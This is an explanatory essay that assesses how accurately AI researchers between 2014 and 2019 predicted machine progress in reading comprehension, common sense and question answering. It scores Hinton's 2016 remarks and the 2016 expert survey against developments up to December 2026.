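# How well AI researchers of the mid-2010s forecast progress in language understanding

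## What machines could do with language in 2014, and what changed

Artificial intelligence researchers use "language understanding" to mean the ability to take in text or speech and respond in ways that depend on its meaning. Between 2014 and 2019, many of them predicted in interviews, papers and surveys how soon computers would read a story and answer questions about it, show common sense, or answer questions on any subject as people do. They made these forecasts just before and during a change in how language programs were built. In 2014 a team normally built a separate program for each language task, and most of those programs failed on simple questions. By 2020 a single program, trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, could take on many of the tasks with little or no preparation for each one.

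### The three abilities

Reading comprehension means answering questions about a text, story or video from what it states or implies. *MCTest* (Richardson, 2013) presented a set of short fictional stories with multiple-choice questions to test it. *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test* (Smith, Greco and colleagues, 2015) reprints part of one story, in which a hairy sailor named Pauly falls asleep on a zoo bench just before closing time. A zoo worker mistakes him for an escaped monkey, and he ends up in a cage. One question asks where Pauly was when the worker saw him. The answer is "asleep on a bench", but the reader has to infer it because no sentence in the story connects the worker with the bench.

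Common sense is the everyday knowledge of people and the physical world that speakers leave unstated. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Readers rely on such knowledge all the time. Davis and Marcus also cite a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd, who built a well-known early language program. A city council refuses some demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". The grammar is identical, but "they" means the council in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Readers can tell which is meant because they know how councils and demonstrators tend to behave.

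In its narrower sense, question answering means answering questions without being given a passage that contains the answer. Examples include school exam questions, which the Allen Institute for AI built its Aristo system to answer, and clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for which IBM built Watson. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) quotes one clue: "When hit by electrons, a phosphor gives off electromagnetic energy in this form." The answer is light. Researchers also used the term loosely for tests that do supply a passage, so a prediction from the period may refer to either kind.

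### How the systems of 2014 and 2015 worked

Davis and Marcus argued that nearly every language program of the time succeeded only at tasks where handling single words and short phrases was enough. The programs handled these words and phrases in different ways.

The simplest way for a machine to answer a question was to use a search engine. Nielsen's *How to answer a question* describes AskMSR, a system that skipped most linguistic analysis. It rewrote the question as one or more search queries, ran them, and extracted an answer from the results. This method works when somebody has already written down the answer in words close to those of the question, but it fails on questions that nobody has asked before. The computer scientist Hector Levesque gave the example of whether an alligator can run the hundred-metre hurdles. According to The New Yorker's *Why Can’t My Computer Understand Me?*,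 a Google search for this returned information about Florida Gators track and field, a university athletics team.

Watson was far more elaborate but still relied on search. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Man vs. Machine*, it analysed the clue to establish what the answer should be, searched its stored encyclopedias and other texts for candidates, computed a confidence for each one, and ranked them. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recounts that it beat two human champions in January 2011. Davis and Marcus concluded that common-sense reasoning had contributed only a little to that success, which came mostly from a large, highly tuned collection of rules for matching phrases in the clue with snippets of documents such as Wikipedia articles.

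Smith and colleagues' program for the MCTest stories shows what word matching could and could not do with a text. For each of the four candidate answers, the program pooled the words of the question and the answer, slid a window along the story, and measured how many of the pooled words fell inside, giving rarer words more weight. It repeated this with windows from 2 to 30 words long, added the scores to some other measures of overlap, and chose the answer with the highest total. This method failed on questions like "What did James not eat for dinner?", because the foods James did eat appear in the story and so score best. Smith and colleagues added a rule that inverted the scores when the question's main verb was negative. They also wrote rules for questions containing words like "before", but dropped them because they helped so little. Some questions depended on the order of events but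 contained no time word that a rule could detect. One example is "What did John do at home?", asked about a story in which John is at the beach and later goes home.

Other hand-built systems worked from grammar. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) tested one on news stories. A parser, a program that labels the parts of a sentence, reduced each sentence to who did what to whom. Given the query "X loves Suse" and a text containing "Kim loves Suse", a rule returned Kim. But the parser missed many relations. For one query, the system had to name the person whose manager, Scooter Brown, was friends with Tom Hanks. The article described Brown as a good friend of Hanks and as "manager for Carly Rae Jepson", but the parser picked up neither relation. Most queries also required combining facts from several sentences, which the rules could not easily do.

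Google Translate relied on statistics about which words occur near each other. Davis and Marcus found that it translated "working" into German correctly in simple sentences, as labouring for an electrician and as functioning for a telephone. It chose the wrong meaning when they put a few words between the subject and "working". In "The electrician who came to fix the telephone is working", it used the German for functioning properly, and in a companion sentence it used the German for labouring to describe the telephone.

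Neural networks, which learn by adjusting large sets of numbers in response to examples, introduced word vectors. A word vector is a list of several hundred numbers that stands for a word, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, explains that what a system learned about one word therefore carried over to words with similar meanings. Combining words into sentences caused problems, and Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, wrote tiny stories to expose them. They tested memory networks, which store the sentences of a story and look up the relevant ones. These networks represented each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, which is the same whatever order the words are in. "What is north of the bedroom?" and "What is the bedroom north of?" contain the same words, so the network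 received the same numbers for both and could not answer them differently. It also looked up only two supporting sentences per question, which was too few when John picked up an apple, went to the office, then went to the kitchen, and the question was where the apple had been before the kitchen. Weston and colleagues fixed both faults by extending the network, but it still failed at finding a route from one room to another, probably because that requires searching through possible paths.

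Recurrent networks kept track of word order by reading a text one word at a time and updating a fixed-length list of numbers. By the end, that list had to hold everything relevant in the passage. Hermann and colleagues, who worked with news articles averaging well over 700 words, identified the list as a bottleneck and addressed it with a mechanism called attention. Their network kept a vector y(t) for every position t in the document and used the question to compute a weight s(t) for each position, with the weights adding up to 1. It then worked from the weighted sum r = Σ s(t)·y(t), so a relevant word could count heavily anywhere in the document.

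In *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), Vinyals and Le built a chatbot by training a recurrent network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles to produce each line from the one before. It correctly answered that the sky was blue and that cats could not fly, but it also said that a spider had three legs and that ten minus two was seventy-two. It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, and a doctor when asked what it did. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes such contradictions to the combination of training on lines from many speakers and always selecting the most likely reply. Vinyals and Le noted that the design neither ensured consistency nor supplied general knowledge of the world.

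### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Weston and colleagues built theirs out of questions because a one-word answer is either right or wrong, whereas free conversation is hard to grade automatically. The benchmark has twenty groups of toy stories, and each group tests a single skill, such as counting or negation, much as programmers test one function at a time. A system passed a group if it answered at least 95% of the questions correctly, a threshold the researchers acknowledged was arbitrary.

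It is hard to design a benchmark that measures the intended ability. Hermann and colleagues made theirs by deleting a name or other key term from a one-line summary of a news article and asking for the missing item. They noticed that a program could complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without reading any article, because "cancer" is the usual word. So they replaced the names and key terms with codes such as ent193 and kept reshuffling the codes, which left the article as the only source of the answer. But removing the names made some queries ambiguous. A car bomb "in X", for example, might have gone off in a district, a city or a province. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) cites a later analysis suggesting that a significant share of the items were ambiguous or too hard even for people, so no system can be expected to score 100%. On multiple-choice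 tests, systems learn to exploit incidental features of the questions, as *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (2020) warns, and sometimes do well without the passage.

The human baseline is the score that people get on a benchmark, and "human-level" usually means matching it. The baseline depends heavily on which people took the test and under what conditions. Weston and colleagues reasoned that anyone who could read the language could get every toy question right. Ferrucci and colleagues used quiz champions, whose baseline is much higher than an average viewer's would be, and analysed nearly 2,000 past games of *Jeopardy!*. Winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, answered an average of 62 percent of the clues and got 92 percent of those right. These figures cover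 only the clues on which the winner was confident and beat the others to the buzzer. The team could test Watson on every clue, so its scores are not quite comparable with the winners' scores.

### How pretraining replaced one system per task

The neural networks of 2015 learned mainly from examples of the task at hand, which someone had to produce. Smith and colleagues noted that MCTest's 660 stories were too few to train such networks. Hermann and colleagues instead generated roughly a million questions automatically from news summaries, but the answers were all names and similar items, so their network did not transfer to MCTest's stories. A core team of about 20 researchers spent three years building Watson, though IBM intended its architecture for wider use.

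Pretraining uses text that nobody has labelled. The training procedure hides one word in a sentence from a book or web page, and a program called a language model assigns a probability to each word that might fill the gap. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the actual word would have received a higher probability, and repeats this billions of times over billions of words. Many models predict the next word instead of a hidden one. Their training reduces the average of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where wₜ is the word at position t. This average would be zero only if the model gave every actual next word a probability of 1. Because the correct words are already in the text, the supply of training examples is almost unlimited.

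Manning argues that learning to guess words helps with other tasks because the exercise is universal, in that grammar, word associations and facts about the world all improve the guess. A model that has to complete "she pulled the pin out of the carrot, and there was a hole in the" does better if it has learned something about pins and carrots. Word vectors also often came from large collections of general text, but each vector represented a word the same way in every sentence. Pretraining also transfers the parts of the model that combine words.

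Adapting the finished model to a task takes much less computation than training it. From 2018 to 2020 the standard method was fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on labelled examples of the task. With the largest models, a written instruction or a few examples in the input, called a prompt, often worked without fine-tuning, which surprised researchers.

Manning dates the break to 2018 and suggests that, in hindsight, the neural networks of 2013 to 2017 may belong to the earlier era. They were better components, but researchers still used them to train a separate system for each task. A forecaster in 2016 could see the components improving quickly but had not yet seen a general model replace the separate systems.

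### Chronology, 2017 to 2026

- 2017: Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer, a neural network built around attention. Each position in a text repeatedly takes in a weighted combination of information from other positions, through many layers, so the network does not have to squeeze a passage into one running summary.
- 2018: Google released BERT, a transformer pretrained by filling in hidden words. Researchers fine-tuned the same model for one task after another.
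- 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3, a much larger transformer pretrained to predict the next word. It could attempt new tasks from a prompt alone.
- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. The company had trained the underlying model further, on human demonstrations and ratings, to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and anyone with a web browser could try it.
- December 2026: The strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A single model converses, answers questions about long documents, answers questions without any document, and writes computer code. These models also work as agents, which means that they carry out long jobs step by step using other software, and they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

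## Collecting the predictions and deciding how to score them

Judging the predictions of 2014 to 2019 against this history requires deciding which statements to include and what would have made each one true. Anyone making those decisions in 2026 already knows what happened, and that knowledge can bias both.

### Which statements qualify

A statement qualifies if it was made publicly, can be dated to 2014 to 2019, and came from an AI researcher or a survey of researchers. Papers, talks, interviews and blog posts all count. Researchers' later recollections of what they expected do not, because knowing the outcome affects how they remember it.

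No collection will be complete. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions about human-level AI as of 2018. Predictions about language are even more scattered, and many are a sentence or two in an interview about something else.

### How a collection goes wrong

Collections of predictions tend to start with the famous misses. People who want to show that AI researchers overpromise often cite Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, who supposedly told Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, traced this and other well-known quotations to their origins. Minsky vehemently denied the remark when he saw it in print, and the article has other plain errors, such as misspelling the name of the robot it describes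 and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Another often-quoted prediction is Herbert Simon's from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services, so he probably did not mean a complete artificial mind. Distorted quotations exaggerate how optimistic the earliest researchers were, but Muehlhauser still concluded that some of them were far too optimistic.

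Collectors can also cherry-pick in favour of forecasters. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observed that writers list a few predictions that look prescient if they believe in long-range forecasting, or a few failures if they doubt it. Readers can't tell from either kind of list how often forecasters are right.

Who collects the predictions also affects which ones are included. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation behind the collection had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews, so its contractors may have gathered the forecasts that were easiest for them to find.

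People who volunteer a prediction differ from people who answer a questionnaire. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, from the research project AI Impacts, shows that about half of the surveys on human-level AI gave dates about a decade later than similar people gave in public statements. The other half roughly agreed with the statements. People with exciting news are presumably more likely to speak up. In language research, sceptics also wrote for the public, so public statements could be biased in either direction, and scoring interviews and surveys separately is safer.

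Hindsight biases the scoring when the scorer chooses what counts as success. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users, so a scorer who knows the internet's history can make the forecast right or wrong by picking a number. The best protection is to write the criterion from the forecaster's words alone, including qualifiers, before looking up what happened. This is only partly possible for old forecasts, since everyone in 2026 knows that chatbots exist, but a scorer can still list the possible criteria and report whether the verdict depends on which one is used.

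### An earlier attempt with 257 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s. Only 95 gave a date for machines with roughly human-level abilities. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which a predictor gave such machines a 50% chance, or the median answer when several experts had replied. If a predictor gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

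AI Impacts pointed out that these rules could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same. Its staff recoded each statement with up to two dates: the earliest year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year by which the speaker implied that it was less likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date. They also removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that one person had repeated within ten years, which left 65 predictions. Under Armstrong's rule the median prediction was 2030, with or without the removals. Under the two-date rule the medians were 2037 and 2033, so the choice of coding rule changed the median by up to seven years.

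A worse problem affected the paper's main finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how predictors had reached their dates, for example from a causal model or on "expert authority", but the paper treated it as a record of who was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, noted that Grace could catch the mistake because the data were public. When AI Impacts classified predictors by occupation, the groups differed. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers, though the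 groups had only 13 and 16 members.

The episode is a good reason to record a speaker's experience separately from their argument, and to keep the exact words next to any number derived from them. For vague claims, Armstrong and Sotala sensibly advise extracting the part that somebody could check, in its most reasonable version, without overstating claims one dislikes or understating claims one favours.

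### A scoring rule for each kind of statement

A probability forecast attaches a number to an outcome, such as a 70% chance that a program will pass a certain exam by 2020. The Brier score is the average squared gap between such numbers and what happened:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a researcher gives 90% to one event, which happens, and 70% to another, which does not. The squared gaps are 0.01 and 0.49, so B is 0.25, the same score as for saying 50% both times. If the researcher had given the second event 20%, B would have been 0.025. Squaring also removes any incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p has an expected score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

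Forecasters are well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, and even good calibration may mean little because, as Muehlhauser notes, anyone can look well calibrated by giving a 50% chance of heads to each toss of a fair coin. Brier scores have a similar weakness, because easy questions produce good scores. Forecasts about language are also harder to score because pretraining brought many milestones closer at once. A respondent to the 2016 survey who didn't foresee this could be wrong on several questions for the same reason, so those errors are not independent evidence of poor judgement.

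Most people who name a year give no probability with it. For these dated forecasts, the natural measure is an error in years:

error = forecast year − actual year

A positive error means the result came sooner than the forecaster expected. If someone predicted in 2016 that a result would come in 2026, and it came in 2020, the error is +6 years. If the forecast was a range, the error is zero when the result came within the range and otherwise the distance to the nearer end. "Within ten years" sets only a latest date, so early arrival does not count against it. If the result has not come by December 2026, a forecast of 2022 was at least four years too early. A six-year error is more serious on a ten-year forecast than on a fifty-year one, so it helps to divide the expected wait by the actual wait as well. For the 2016 forecast, this gives 10/4, or 2.5.

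Undated forecasts such as "a long way off" can't be scored with the same arithmetic. Ten years is a workable threshold, and it is also the point at which Muehlhauser starts to call a forecast long-range. A forecast of "a very long time" then counts as misleading if the result arrived within ten years, and a forecast of "soon" counts as misleading if it did not. Because the threshold is arbitrary, each verdict should be reported with the actual wait. Many of these forecasts are also hedged with "may", which strictly rules nothing out, so they can be misleading without being false.

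A forecast of method predicts which techniques will work, regardless of when. If a researcher says that machines will never follow stories without hand-written rules about everyday life, one system that does so without such rules refutes the claim. To score a claim that larger networks will be enough, the scorer has to check what else the builders added. A remark that some technique "would help" is consistent with almost any outcome, so it deserves little credit. Method and timing need separate scores because researchers can be right about the method and wrong about the timing by decades.

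### Feasible, demonstrated or reliable in use

The scorer has to define the event before applying any of these rules. A task is feasible when a well-funded laboratory could build a system to do it if it tried. It is demonstrated when a system has done it to a stated standard, with published results. It is reliable in use when people who did not build the system can depend on it for cases that nobody selected. These dates can be years apart. If a task became feasible in 2018, was demonstrated in 2020 and became reliable in 2024, a forecast of 2021 has an error of +3, +1 or −3 years, depending on which event is scored.

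Nobody can directly observe when a task becomes feasible, so people usually guess the date from a later demonstration. Scoring a prediction about reliability requires an acceptable failure rate, which forecasters seldom give. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate the forecasts had to be. A demonstration is easier to date, but the system's builders may have shown only their best examples.

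Scoring should follow the forecaster's wording when it makes clear what counts as fulfilling the prediction. The 2016 survey, for example, asked when tasks would be feasible. When the wording is unclear, the sensible default is to count a prediction as fulfilled once a system has demonstrated the task, with more weight on results from a complete test than on selected examples.

Remarks in interviews come with no resolution rules, but it is far better to fix the scoring criterion beforehand. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from the forecasting platform Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had resolved by June 2023.

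### Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 interview

The University of Toronto's news service interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of modern AI, while he was working at Google and the university. The interview, Robinson's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, is undated, but according to a caption, Wired had recently put him on its 2016 list of global influencers. It contains several predictions that need different treatment.

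One prediction was about the size of networks. Hinton said that it was hard to train networks with more than about a billion weights (the adjustable numbers on a network's connections), and that in five years researchers would be able to train networks with a trillion. This implied a thousandfold increase by 2021, or a doubling every six months. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* presented a Google design that made it possible to train models with up to a trillion weights, so the forecast's error is zero.

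The Google models were sparse, meaning each piece of text passed through only some of the weights. Hinton had spoken only of training a trillion weights, so these models meet his wording. A scorer who required a network to use all its weights for every piece of text might say the milestone came later than forecast, since GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020 and Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022. The forecast was also comparatively easy. Armstrong and Sotala argue that people predict progress fairly well when it takes hard work and money, and badly when it takes new insight. Enlarging a network depends heavily on money, which Hinton's employer was spending.

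He added that a machine might need only a trillion weights to exceed the abilities of a brain with a thousand times as many. In a later *60 Minutes* interview, which Digital Scholarship excerpts, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and knew far more than a person does. This is his own assessment, and it covers only knowledge, so it doesn't settle whether chatbots exceed the brain's abilities overall.

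Hinton suspected that existing types of network were not the best, and he was most excited about searching for radically new types that could learn from far less data. The transformer arrived within a year or so, but it was built around attention, which Hermann and colleagues were already using in 2015. Language models improved by training on far more data. Hinton also said that faster computers and bigger data sets would keep progress rapid, and that has held up much better.

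Hinton also thought it would probably be "quite a long time" before people needed to worry about machines taking over. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could warn the public about that, as he says in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. He had changed his mind in under seven years, but that does not establish that the worry is justified, so it cannot be used to score his prediction.

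The prediction about language is the hardest to score. Hinton said that it "may be a very long time" before computers could understand poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. This forecast covers three abilities, gives no date, is hedged with "may", and does not define the human baseline. The university's headline, "getting jokes ... that could take time", leaves out poetry, satire and the comparison with people.

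The prediction about jokes has the most evidence. In April 2022, between five and six years after the interview, Google presented PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes it had not seen before. In one joke, "pod" could mean a group of whales or a cluster of Google's chips, and PaLM explained the double meaning. Google showed a few selected examples and did not compare them with human explanations, so they establish little more than that a machine could explain some jokes.

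Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* presents AI's ability to understand jokes as the turning point in his thinking. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton gave a broader reason, saying he became alarmed at the beginning of 2023 because he thought digital intelligence might be better than the brain's analogue kind. Information Age also reports that he told his audience AI was still terrible at telling jokes. Telling a joke well is a different skill from understanding one, so this does not make the 2016 forecast correct.

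Later studies tested explanation more systematically. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave models written descriptions of about 300 captioned cartoons and checked their explanations against a list of required points. In one cartoon, a politician tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote", and the explanation had to cover both meanings of "weasel", the animal and the insult. OpenAI's o3 covered 87.5% of the required points overall and about 60% of the 100 points that models missed most often. The automatic grader was slightly lenient, and the study had no score for human readers.

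In *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) were less impressed. They had eight models explain 600 jokes, and none could reliably handle every type. Puns on a word with two meanings were easiest, and jokes about news events were among the hardest. One joke depended on a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The larger models in that example recognised the reference, but their smaller versions missed it. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

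The human baseline for jokes varies widely. In the caption tests of *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), an expert caption writer scored perfectly at matching captions to cartoons and at ranking them, while non-experts did much worse. Yet on two other tasks, the expert agreed with the public's preferences only 60% of the time on one and 40% on the other. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes a specially tuned model that was slightly worse at picking the funnier caption than Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the magazine's caption contest. Mankoff was the best of five experts, so matching him is a far higher bar than matching "people".

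Tests also get harder as models improve, so scorers who always adopt the newest test will keep finding that machines fall short. After GPT-4 Turbo reached about 70% at choosing the funnier of two captions, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) replaced the pairs with a harder task, in which a model has to find one top-ten caption among others ranked around 1,000th.

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) is only weak support for Hinton's forecast, because it measures shared taste, and people often understand a joke without finding it funny. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, picked the funniest of ten cards in a party game. They matched a human player's choice in only 13 to 18% of rounds, against 10% for random picks. But a program trained on human choices reached only about 20%, and the data can't be used to measure how often two people would agree.

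Explanation is therefore the better criterion, and by it the prediction of "a very long time" was misleading for jokes. Machines explained some new jokes within six years, and within nine they got most of the required points on a demanding set. It is plausible that they explain jokes as well as ordinary readers do, but these studies don't prove it.

The evidence on poetry is thinner. In *Poller* (2026), five poets rated a model's understanding of their own poems and gave it more than 76 out of 100 on each of eight dimensions. *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* (2026) reports a low of 73.75 for GPT-4's grasp of the language in one group of poems, some of which drew on ancient Chinese literature. Without ratings of human readers on the same poems, we can't tell whether these scores mean the models understand poetry "as well as people". None of these studies tests satire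 separately. The poetry and satire parts of Hinton's forecast are therefore still unresolved after ten years, and neither counts against him.

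## Scoring the expert surveys

Hinton gave no date or probability with his remark about jokes. That same year, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers for both. Their survey covered 32 tasks, eleven of which involve language.

### How the 2016 survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. About 21% replied, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views about AI's future might have been more likely to answer if it had. On average, respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field, though Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. Most respondents worked in universities.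 The sample was not limited to people who worked on language.

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire respondents saw, estimates that all seven parts take 12 minutes and asks for "current best guesses". Each respondent saw four of the 32 tasks, picked at random, so only 27 to 47 people answered questions about each language task.

Those people answered one of two versions of the question. Some estimated how many years it would take until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the task would be feasible. Others estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions cover the same beliefs, so a perfectly consistent person would give matching answers to both.

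A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. So a task may have been feasible even if no one had publicly demonstrated it.

### Eleven language tasks, judged in December 2026

The table uses the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The three columns of years, counted from 2016, come from the respondents who named years. The percentages come from the other respondents and refer to the ten years that ended in mid-2026. The last column is a new judgement of whether the task is feasible now.

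| Task | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Chance within ten years | Feasible by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language as well as a team of experts, using one bilingual document | 2026 | 2036 | 2066 | 20% | Uncertain |
| Translate speech in a new language, learning it only from subtitled films | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 30% | Uncertain |
| Translate most texts as well as a fluent bilingual with no skill in translation | 2019 | 2023 | 2031 | 50% | Yes |
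| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 | 40% | Uncertain |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2021 | 2026 | 2036 | 65% | Yes |
| Read a text aloud so that an expert listener cannot tell the result from a voice actor | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 50% | Uncertain |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2019 | 2021 | 2026 | 50% | Yes |
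| Answer easily searchable open-ended questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 | 2031 | 50% | Yes |
| Give good answers to factual questions that have no definite answer | 2020 | 2026 | 2033 | 40% | Yes |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2018 | 2023 | 2031 | 25% | Yes |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list | 2026 | 2046 | 2066 | 1% | No |

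The survey gave an example of each of the three kinds of question: a factual one ("How many species of lizard can be found in Great Britain?"), an open-ended one (what it means if the lights dim when the microwave comes on), and one with no definite answer (whether it is safe to see a chiropractor). Current models handle all three kinds, and they can search the web while doing so. They also meet the survey's modest standard for translation, which was the level of someone who speaks both languages but has never learned to translate.

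Scoring the essay forecast depends on what "plagiarism detectors" meant in 2016, which was software that looked for copied text. An essay that a model composes from scratch passes that test. Many schools have since adopted software that looks for machine writing, but using it to score the forecast would change what was forecast.

Four tasks are uncertain. On whether a machine can match a team of experts on a newly discovered language, the answer seems more likely to be no, but only a purpose-made test could settle it. For the other three, subtitled films, phone banking and reading aloud, the answer seems more likely to be yes. The question about films sets no standard of quality, and a leading laboratory could probably build some version of the system. In phone banking, current models can hold the conversation and operate the bank's software, but the question also requires that they annoy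 customers no more than people do. Synthetic speech is very convincing over short passages, though an expert listener is harder to fool than an ordinary one.

The novel milestone counts as unmet because no AI-written novel is known to have made the best-seller list. But making the list also depends on publicity, and the survey asked only whether the writing would be good enough.

### Scoring the first six years

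Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, first gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.19 across all 32 tasks. He soon revised his judgments on two tasks, and the score rose to 0.21. The entire increase came from his revised judgment on whether machines could explain their moves in computer games.

In the revised version, Levermore used only the answers of respondents who had named years, since the ten-year period for the percentage answers had not yet ended. From the median answers, he worked out the implied chance that a task would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey. If that date fell between two stated points, he used the lower probability, and he treated anything below 10% as 10%. He then checked whether any publicly known system had done the task by February 2023, about a year after the forecast date, because the definition of "feasible"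 gives a laboratory a year to build the system.

By Levermore's count, ten tasks had been achieved, and the experts had expected about nine. He also tested whether consistently later or earlier forecasts would have done better. Multiplying all the waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the experts had some idea of which tasks would come first. Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate, but warned that his verdicts were somewhat subjective.

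In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander compared years instead of probabilities. He set the median forecast year for each task beside the year he thought AI had first done it. He reported that the experts had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and called their overall performance "just right". His table seems to contain seven or eight forecasts that were too early, depending on whether an error of half a year counts, but there are errors in both directions.

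The early and late errors fall on different kinds of task, though. Alexander dates six tasks earlier than the experts expected: transcription, open-ended questions, questions without definite answers, simple Python programs, explanations of game moves, and reconstructing a scene from video. Five of those six involve producing text or code. Of the five tasks he lists as overdue, three are video-game tasks and one is folding laundry. Levermore also noticed that AI had moved faster than the experts expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics. Forecasts can therefore be good on average across 32 tasks but consistently wrong about language.

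Alexander's dates for the individual language tasks show the same pattern. The experts' forecasts were four years too late for transcription, open-ended questions and questions without definite answers. They had the right year for the school essay and were one year too early for plain factual questions. They also expected phone banking in 2022, but Alexander did not think it had arrived.

Levermore's method can be applied to the eleven language tasks alone. Plain factual questions are the only task for which the median respondent had reached a 50% chance within 5.5 years. The other ten all round to 10%. Levermore marked seven of the language tasks false: both kinds of new-language translation, ordinary translation, phone banking, reading aloud, the essay and the novel. Each had a 10% forecast, so each contributes (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. He marked transcription and the two less clear-cut kinds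 of question true, and each of these contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Plain factual questions, also true, contribute (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The score is therefore

B = (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 0.25) / 11 = 2.75 / 11 = 0.25.

A person who answered 50% to every question would have earned the same score. The experts scored 0.19 on the other 21 tasks, so they did worse on language than on the rest.

### How much depends on the judge

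Levermore marked the school essay false in February 2023, but Alexander dated it to that year. Changing Levermore's verdict to true replaces 0.01 with 0.81 in the sum and raises the language score from 0.25 to 0.32.

Ordinary translation is just as contestable. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Scoring forecasts*, a reader counted it as a success after a few quick tests of ChatGPT and asked why Levermore had not. The reply was based on "questionable anecdata" from two bilingual friends and a third who had taken a university module in translation, all of whom thought they translated web pages better than AI did. If translation and the essay both count as successes, the score rises to 0.40, while forecasts with timelines 1.5 times shorter would have scored 0.32. The conclusion that the experts had the timing about right then no longer holds for language.

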